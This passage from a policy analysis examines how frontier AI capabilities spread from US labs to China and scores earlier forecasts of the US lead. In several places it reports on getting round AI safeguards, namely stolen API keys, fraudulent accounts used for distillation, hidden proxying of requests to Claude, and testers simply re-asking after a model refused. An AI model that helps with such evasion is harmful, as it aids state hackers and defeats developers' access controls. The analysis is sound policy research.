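Stolen access defeats identity checks more directly. Companies that build products on a model use an API key, a kind of password for programs, and a thief with the key looks like the customer who passed the checks. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen keys. Prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, according to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026). The controls may have made accounts scarcer, or more people may just want them, but an intelligence service can afford the higher prices in either case.

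Some state users may reach an American model without intending to. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. One request, from a user probably affiliated with the PLA, contained surveillance footage of a person being tracked. If the allegation is right, that user got help from an American model but also revealed the surveillance to Anthropic.

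### Restricted release and its limits

Keeping the strongest models off the open market has worked better. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models up to August 2026, and the groups in its report used the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, attacking about 30 AI companies in four days, but never reached it. State hackers with hosted access were therefore at the frontier until the spring of 2026 and somewhat behind it afterwards. The evidence is still only that Anthropic found no misuse of the stronger models, and a capable intelligence service would try hard to avoid detection.

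Restricting access to a frontier model gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers can find them with an equally strong model. How much time they get depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, defenders had less than five months. Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag suggests that GLM-5.3 had not quite caught up, and that an open-weight model would have reached Mythos Preview's level in October or November.

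After that, account controls stop mattering for that level of ability, because nobody needs an account to run a downloaded model. Trained refusals are also a weak barrier. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's tasks, and the testers simply asked again.

Governments have done little about this. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Chip controls are a weak substitute, because one server is enough to run K3. Installing security updates faster is the most reliable protection left, and it would also stop many attacks that hackers already carry out with hosted models.

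### Lag, money and organizational change

A Chinese state-sponsored group ran a large operation with Claude Code within about four months of its general release. Access can be much quicker. For example, MiniMax's fraudulent accounts moved to a new Claude model within a day. A state that runs its own copy of an open-weight model is four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber tasks. No state hacker is publicly known to have used Mythos Preview against its maker's wishes.

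A long automated attempt on a simulated network cost between about $1 and $85, and the key's owner is charged when a hacker uses a stolen API key.

State hackers needed little organizational change because they already work in small teams at computers. In the Russian case, the operator's main remaining job was to refine the instructions that the AI followed.

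## Earlier predictions compared with the record

Since 2017, executives, officials and researchers have made public forecasts of how quickly AI would spread between countries, and enough time has passed to judge most of them. A forecast can fairly be called right if what it described had happened by December 2026. It is untestable if its wording is too vague to check or if only secret evidence could settle it.

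Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made several predictions, including one at a Washington technology summit, reported in the World Economic Forum's *The US is losing to China in the AI race* (2017), and one before a Senate committee, reported in the South China Morning Post's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt stresses ‘urgency’ in countering China on artificial intelligence*. Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) covers the findings of a national commission he chaired. Officials stated aims more often than forecasts. Sullivan (2022), then President Biden's national security adviser, explained the thinking behind the chip controls three weeks before BIS announced them in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, estimated the American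 lead in a speech covered by Breaking Defense's *Raimondo calls for beefing up tech export controls to counter China* (2023).

Horowitz published his forecasts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, and Cottier published his in the Rethink Priorities study of GPT-3. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, by Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding (2023), argued that fear of China should not stop Washington from regulating AI. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), analyzed who gains when training gets cheaper. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted leaks to China in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, includes a theft of model weights. In May 2025, the security firm Recorded Future estimated how far China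 lagged.

| Who and when | Forecast or aim | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, November 2017 | The US leads for five years, then China catches up "extremely quickly" | The lag fell from about 19 months to about four by January 2025, but China has not drawn level | Partly right |
| Horowitz, May 2018 | Civilian-led AI will "diffuse more rapidly to militaries around the world" | Chinese military units asked for DeepSeek within two months of R1 | Right |
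| Horowitz, May 2018 | Organizational requirements "are likely to be significant" | The Pentagon took three years to give most staff a chatbot | Right so far |
| Schmidt, February 2021 | The US is "one or two years ahead of China, not five or 10" | Chinese models as good as GPT-3 came about 19 months after it | Right |
| Schmidt's commission, March 2021 | A few years' lead, which China could overturn unless the government acts | The lead was under two years, and the government did act | Lead too long; warning untestable |
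| Sullivan, September 2022 | Keep "as large of a lead as possible" | Chip controls probably added one to six months | Untestable |
| BIS, October 2022 | Keep technology with military uses from China's armed forces | Units kept seeking Nvidia chips and could download models trained on them | Mostly missed |
| Cottier, 2022 | 70%: the top three developers become "more closed on average" | They publish far less about their best models | Right |
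| Cottier, 2022 | 65%: Google will "open-source fewer of their best-performing language models" | Google keeps the weights of its Gemini models | Right |
| Cottier, 2022 | Computing power is the main barrier to developing a model | It still is, but a tenfold shortage cost Chinese developers only months | Right, but overstated |
| Cottier, 2022 | Limiting diffusion is "much easier" if training is costly and weights stay closed | Mythos Preview had no open equal for five to seven months | Right |
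| Toner, Xiao and Ding, June 2023 | China trails by "years, not months" | The lag was four to 14 months from 2023 to 2025 | Wrong |
| Pilz and colleagues, November 2023 | Cheaper training lets followers in while big spenders stay ahead | Both happened | Right |
| Raimondo, December 2023 | "We're a couple of years ahead of China" | Never more than 14 months from 2023 on | Wrong |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Key breakthroughs leak to China "in the next 12-24 months" | No public evidence of such a leak, though methods spread quickly | Untestable |
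| AI 2027, April 2025 | China steals a leading American model's weights in February 2027 | The date has not arrived | Not yet due |
| Recorded Future, May 2025 | China lags by "approximately three to six months" | More than eight months by December 2025, four to eight in 2026 | Slightly too short |

### How far behind China was

Before 2024, forecasters mostly overestimated the American lead. Toner, Xiao and Ding reported that the Chinese researchers they had spoken with put their country's language models at least two or three years behind. By that estimate, no Chinese company would have matched GPT-4, released in March 2023, before the spring of 2025. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and it matched o1-preview, which was four months old and much stronger than GPT-4. The gap is some months longer on private tests, but still not years long.

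Toner, Xiao and Ding had judged Chinese models partly by their most publicized examples. Baidu introduced its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with prerecorded demonstrations, and users found that it made mistakes in basic mathematics. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's WuDao 2.0 had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it reached that number by combining several models. These criticisms were fair, but the two products were a poor guide to the whole field, and the article does not mention DeepSeek, which did more than either developer to close the gap.

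According to the article, the forecast failed partly because Chinese researchers could legally rent the newest American chips from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. BIS did not restrict this until November 2026.

Toner, Xiao and Ding were right that China was not about to surge ahead. They argued that its developers benefited from following the leaders and would slow down if the leaders did. Chinese companies still follow, but the prediction that they would slow down remains untested because the leaders have not slowed. The three also expected censorship to hold Chinese chatbots back. It may have done so to some extent, but Kimi K3 was no more than about six months behind the leaders.

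Raimondo's estimate of "a couple of years" was at least ten months too long. Her promise in the same speech not to let China catch up has held, since no Chinese model has matched the best American ones overall. She also complained that BIS's budget was about $200 million, the same as a decade earlier. The flat budget helps explain how so many chips reached Chinese companies despite the rules.

Schmidt's estimates of China's lag have varied more than the lag itself. His 2021 estimate of one or two years was accurate. He later thought China was two to two and a half years behind, then told Bloomberg "I'm now wrong" after Chinese companies released models such as Qwen, according to CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*. In November 2024 he told a Harvard audience that the United States was falling behind and that Chinese companies had matched American chips, according to The Harvard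 Crimson (2024). Both claims were wrong. R1, released two months later, was about four months behind, and Huawei's leading chip in 2025 was slower than the H100, which Nvidia had launched in 2022.

Later forecasters tended to underestimate the gap between American and Chinese models. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at roughly two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched models like Claude Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks on their own. But Britain's AI Security Institute found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in cyber tasks, which are a demanding test of that ability.

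The US government's public estimates varied just as widely. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said China was not "years and years behind" and guessed a lag of three to six months. His estimate was about a year and a half lower than Raimondo's, a drop larger than the whole measured lag at any time since 2023. In April 2026, government testers at CAISI measured a lag of eight months.

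Most of these errors reflect the timing of model releases. Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote three months after GPT-4 came out, and Raimondo spoke while it was still unbeaten. Schmidt reversed himself within weeks of new Chinese releases, and commentators announced that China had caught up within days of Kimi K3. Each treated an unusually wide or narrow gap as normal. A constant estimate of seven months, Epoch AI's average for 2023 to 2025, would never have been wrong by more than seven months during that period.

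### Publication, computing power and cheaper training

Only Cottier among these forecasters attached probabilities to his predictions, so his can be graded by Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecast scores 0, and answering "50 percent" every time scores 0.25. Cottier's two forecasts about publication score (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and (1 − 0.65)² = 0.12.

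Two forecasts are too few to prove skill, and the one about Google was fairly easy because Google had already decided not to release its two newest large models, LaMDA and PaLM, when Cottier made it. The forecast about the top three developers was more informative, because all the developers he studied were still publishing their designs and training settings at the time. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, but that model scores about ten points below GPT-5, released the same month.

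Cottier also gave a 70 percent chance that at least one developer would stay within a year of the frontier for five years and deliberately spread its models. This has held for four years. He suggested Meta, but by 2026 Chinese companies were publishing most of the best open-weight models. He expected the leaders to stay more than two years ahead of other developers, but didn't specify which others. That is probably still true of universities and most governments, if they have to train a model themselves, but it was wrong about Chinese companies.

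He was right that computing power is the main barrier to training. American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent, according to an essay in Foreign Affairs. But the barrier has delayed followers less than its size suggests. A tenfold shortage should have put Chinese developers about 17 months behind, and their actual lag has been shorter.

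His claim about limiting diffusion holds only if training is very expensive and nobody has published the weights of a comparable model. Both conditions held for Mythos Preview until Zhipu published the weights of a model with similar ability. Any company in the world can end the second condition by publishing such weights, so a leader that keeps its own weights secret can delay diffusion but not prevent it.

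Pilz and colleagues explain why followers and leaders can both gain at once. They write a model's performance p as a function of the money i spent on training:

p = f(i)

Chips get cheaper and training methods get better every year, so a given level of performance costs less to reach (the access effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same money also buys a better model (the performance effect). A small developer can therefore reach last year's frontier, while a developer with more money uses the same improvements to move beyond it.

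Their paper does not give a lag in months, but its assumptions imply one. Suppose a follower spends a tenth as much as the leader and neither changes its budget. If better methods cut the computing needed to a third each year, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, money goes 3 × √2, or about 4.2, times as far each year. The follower then reaches the leader's starting level after

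log 10 / log 4.2 ≈ 1.6 years, or 19 months.

The actual Chinese lag is less than half of that. Part of the difference is because Chinese companies have raised their budgets too. The rest comes from routes that Pilz and colleagues discuss only briefly or leave out. They expected new methods to spread only through leaks or parallel invention as leading companies stopped publishing, but DeepSeek publishes its methods for anyone to use. They also thought that a company selling hosted access keeps control over how customers use its model, but distillation through fraudulent accounts showed that this control is incomplete.

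Pilz and colleagues expected the leaders to pull further ahead by raising their budgets faster than anyone else. Their lead has grown in points on Epoch AI's scale, but not in months.

They also predicted that dangerous abilities would appear first in the most expensive models and then spread, which would give defenders some time to use the better model first. This happened with cyber attacks in 2026, when defenders had five to seven months.

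### The aims of the chip controls

Before 2022, the American government tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies. Sullivan called this a "sliding scale" and said it no longer suited advanced chips, where the lead should be "as large as possible." BIS officials tied the October rules to that phrase at a public briefing, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). But the phrase sets no number, so any lead would satisfy it, even a shrinking one if the alternative was worse. Outsiders can at best estimate how much the controls added to the lead, which is probably a few months.

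BIS stated the more specific aims of restricting China's ability to buy advanced chips, build supercomputers and make its own advanced chips. The controls have restricted chipmaking more than buying, because Chinese companies found several ways around the limits on Nvidia's chips.

BIS also said that China's armed forces used such chips to improve "military decision making, planning, and logistics". Chinese units have since sought language models for much the same work, and they could get them without buying a controlled chip. BIS was thinking mainly of supercomputers and weapons design when it wrote the 2022 rules. ChatGPT came out seven weeks after the announcement, and few people then expected companies to give away models close to the frontier.

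Sullivan cited sanctions on Russia as evidence that controls could wear down an enemy's forces over time, since Russia was reduced to using dishwasher chips in military equipment. That may be true of weapons, but the sanctions did not stop Sber from publishing a very large language model in 2025.

### Leaks and theft

Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that American laboratories were developing the key methods for the next generation of AI, including new uses of reinforcement learning. He thought these secrets would soon matter more than a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger. He wrote that China would not even need a spy operation to get them, because a visitor could pick them up at parties in San Francisco.

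His forecast covered June 2025 to June 2026. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already used one of the methods he had in mind, reinforcement learning, to build R1 by January 2025. This supports his view that American companies could not keep such methods to themselves for long. It doesn't show a leak, because OpenAI had publicly demonstrated that the approach worked, and competent researchers could work out the rest themselves. He also did not define a "key" breakthrough, so a reader could count almost any shared idea as confirming the forecast.

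Chinese models are four to eight months behind American ones. If secrets had leaked freely and were worth more than a hundredfold advantage in computing, the two should now be level, so either some secrets have not leaked or computing power matters more than Aschenbrenner thought.

AI 2027 is easier to score because it gives a date. In the scenario, Chinese agents steal the weights of the leading American company's newest model in February 2027. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, predicts how well American and Chinese projects will protect their weights and, separately, their methods. Laboratories rarely let outsiders measure their security against the most capable spies, so most of this forecast will be hard to check even after its dates pass.

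Nobody has publicly shown that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, though a theft could have stayed secret. Forecasters who predicted theft focused less on distillation, which gave Chinese developers part of the same benefit at less risk.

### Training mistaken for fielding

Nearly every published estimate of the American lead measures how long Chinese companies take to train a comparable model. Officials used these estimates to argue about military power. Raimondo said the United States was "a couple of years ahead", then warned that AI technology in the wrong hands was as deadly as any weapon. Her argument omits the steps of getting the model into an armed force and teaching people to use it.

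*National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding 2023) warned senators against a similar mistake three months after Ding's article with Toner and Xiao. Ding told them to distinguish a country's ability to innovate from its ability to spread innovations, and said that China looked much weaker on the second. He overestimated China's lag in training, which is easy to measure, but was more careful about the slower spread of innovations. The PLA's record fits his argument, because there is no sign that it has given most of its staff a chatbot. But the PLA is only one organization, and it hides much of what it does, while Ding was describing a whole country.

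Of the earlier predictions, Horowitz's general forecasts from 2018 have held up best. He expected commercial AI to spread quickly and armed forces to differ mainly in how they used it. He also expected autocracies to find it appealing to hand some military decisions to software because they do not trust their own people. The PLA's interest in AI as a remedy for weak officers fits this, though there is no public evidence that it has handed over any decisions.

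His more specific guesses were less accurate. He named Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore as places whose companies might lead or follow closely, and none of them has produced a leading language model. He expected narrow systems, each built for one task, to matter most to armed forces for two decades, but general-purpose language models reached the Pentagon's classified networks within about six years. He thought the United States was most at risk of clinging to old methods. So far its forces use language models more widely than China's do, although neither has tried the kind of reorganization he had in mind.

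Horowitz had also warned that AI would spread slowly if computing stayed too expensive for companies in most countries. Computing did stay too expensive, but AI spread anyway because Chinese and American companies published models for free. Forecasters overrated computing power as a barrier largely because they assumed each country would have to train its own model.

The earlier predictions underestimated how long armed forces take to adopt a model, even for simple uses. ChatGPT took almost seven months to join GenAI.mil, about as long as the average American lead over China from 2023 to 2025. An armed force that takes that long to approve each new model loses most of the advantage of having the best developers at home, unless its rival is equally slow. A forecast of the military balance therefore needs both countries' approval times as well as the gap between their laboratories, but none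 of the officials who quoted a lead in years or months included approval times.
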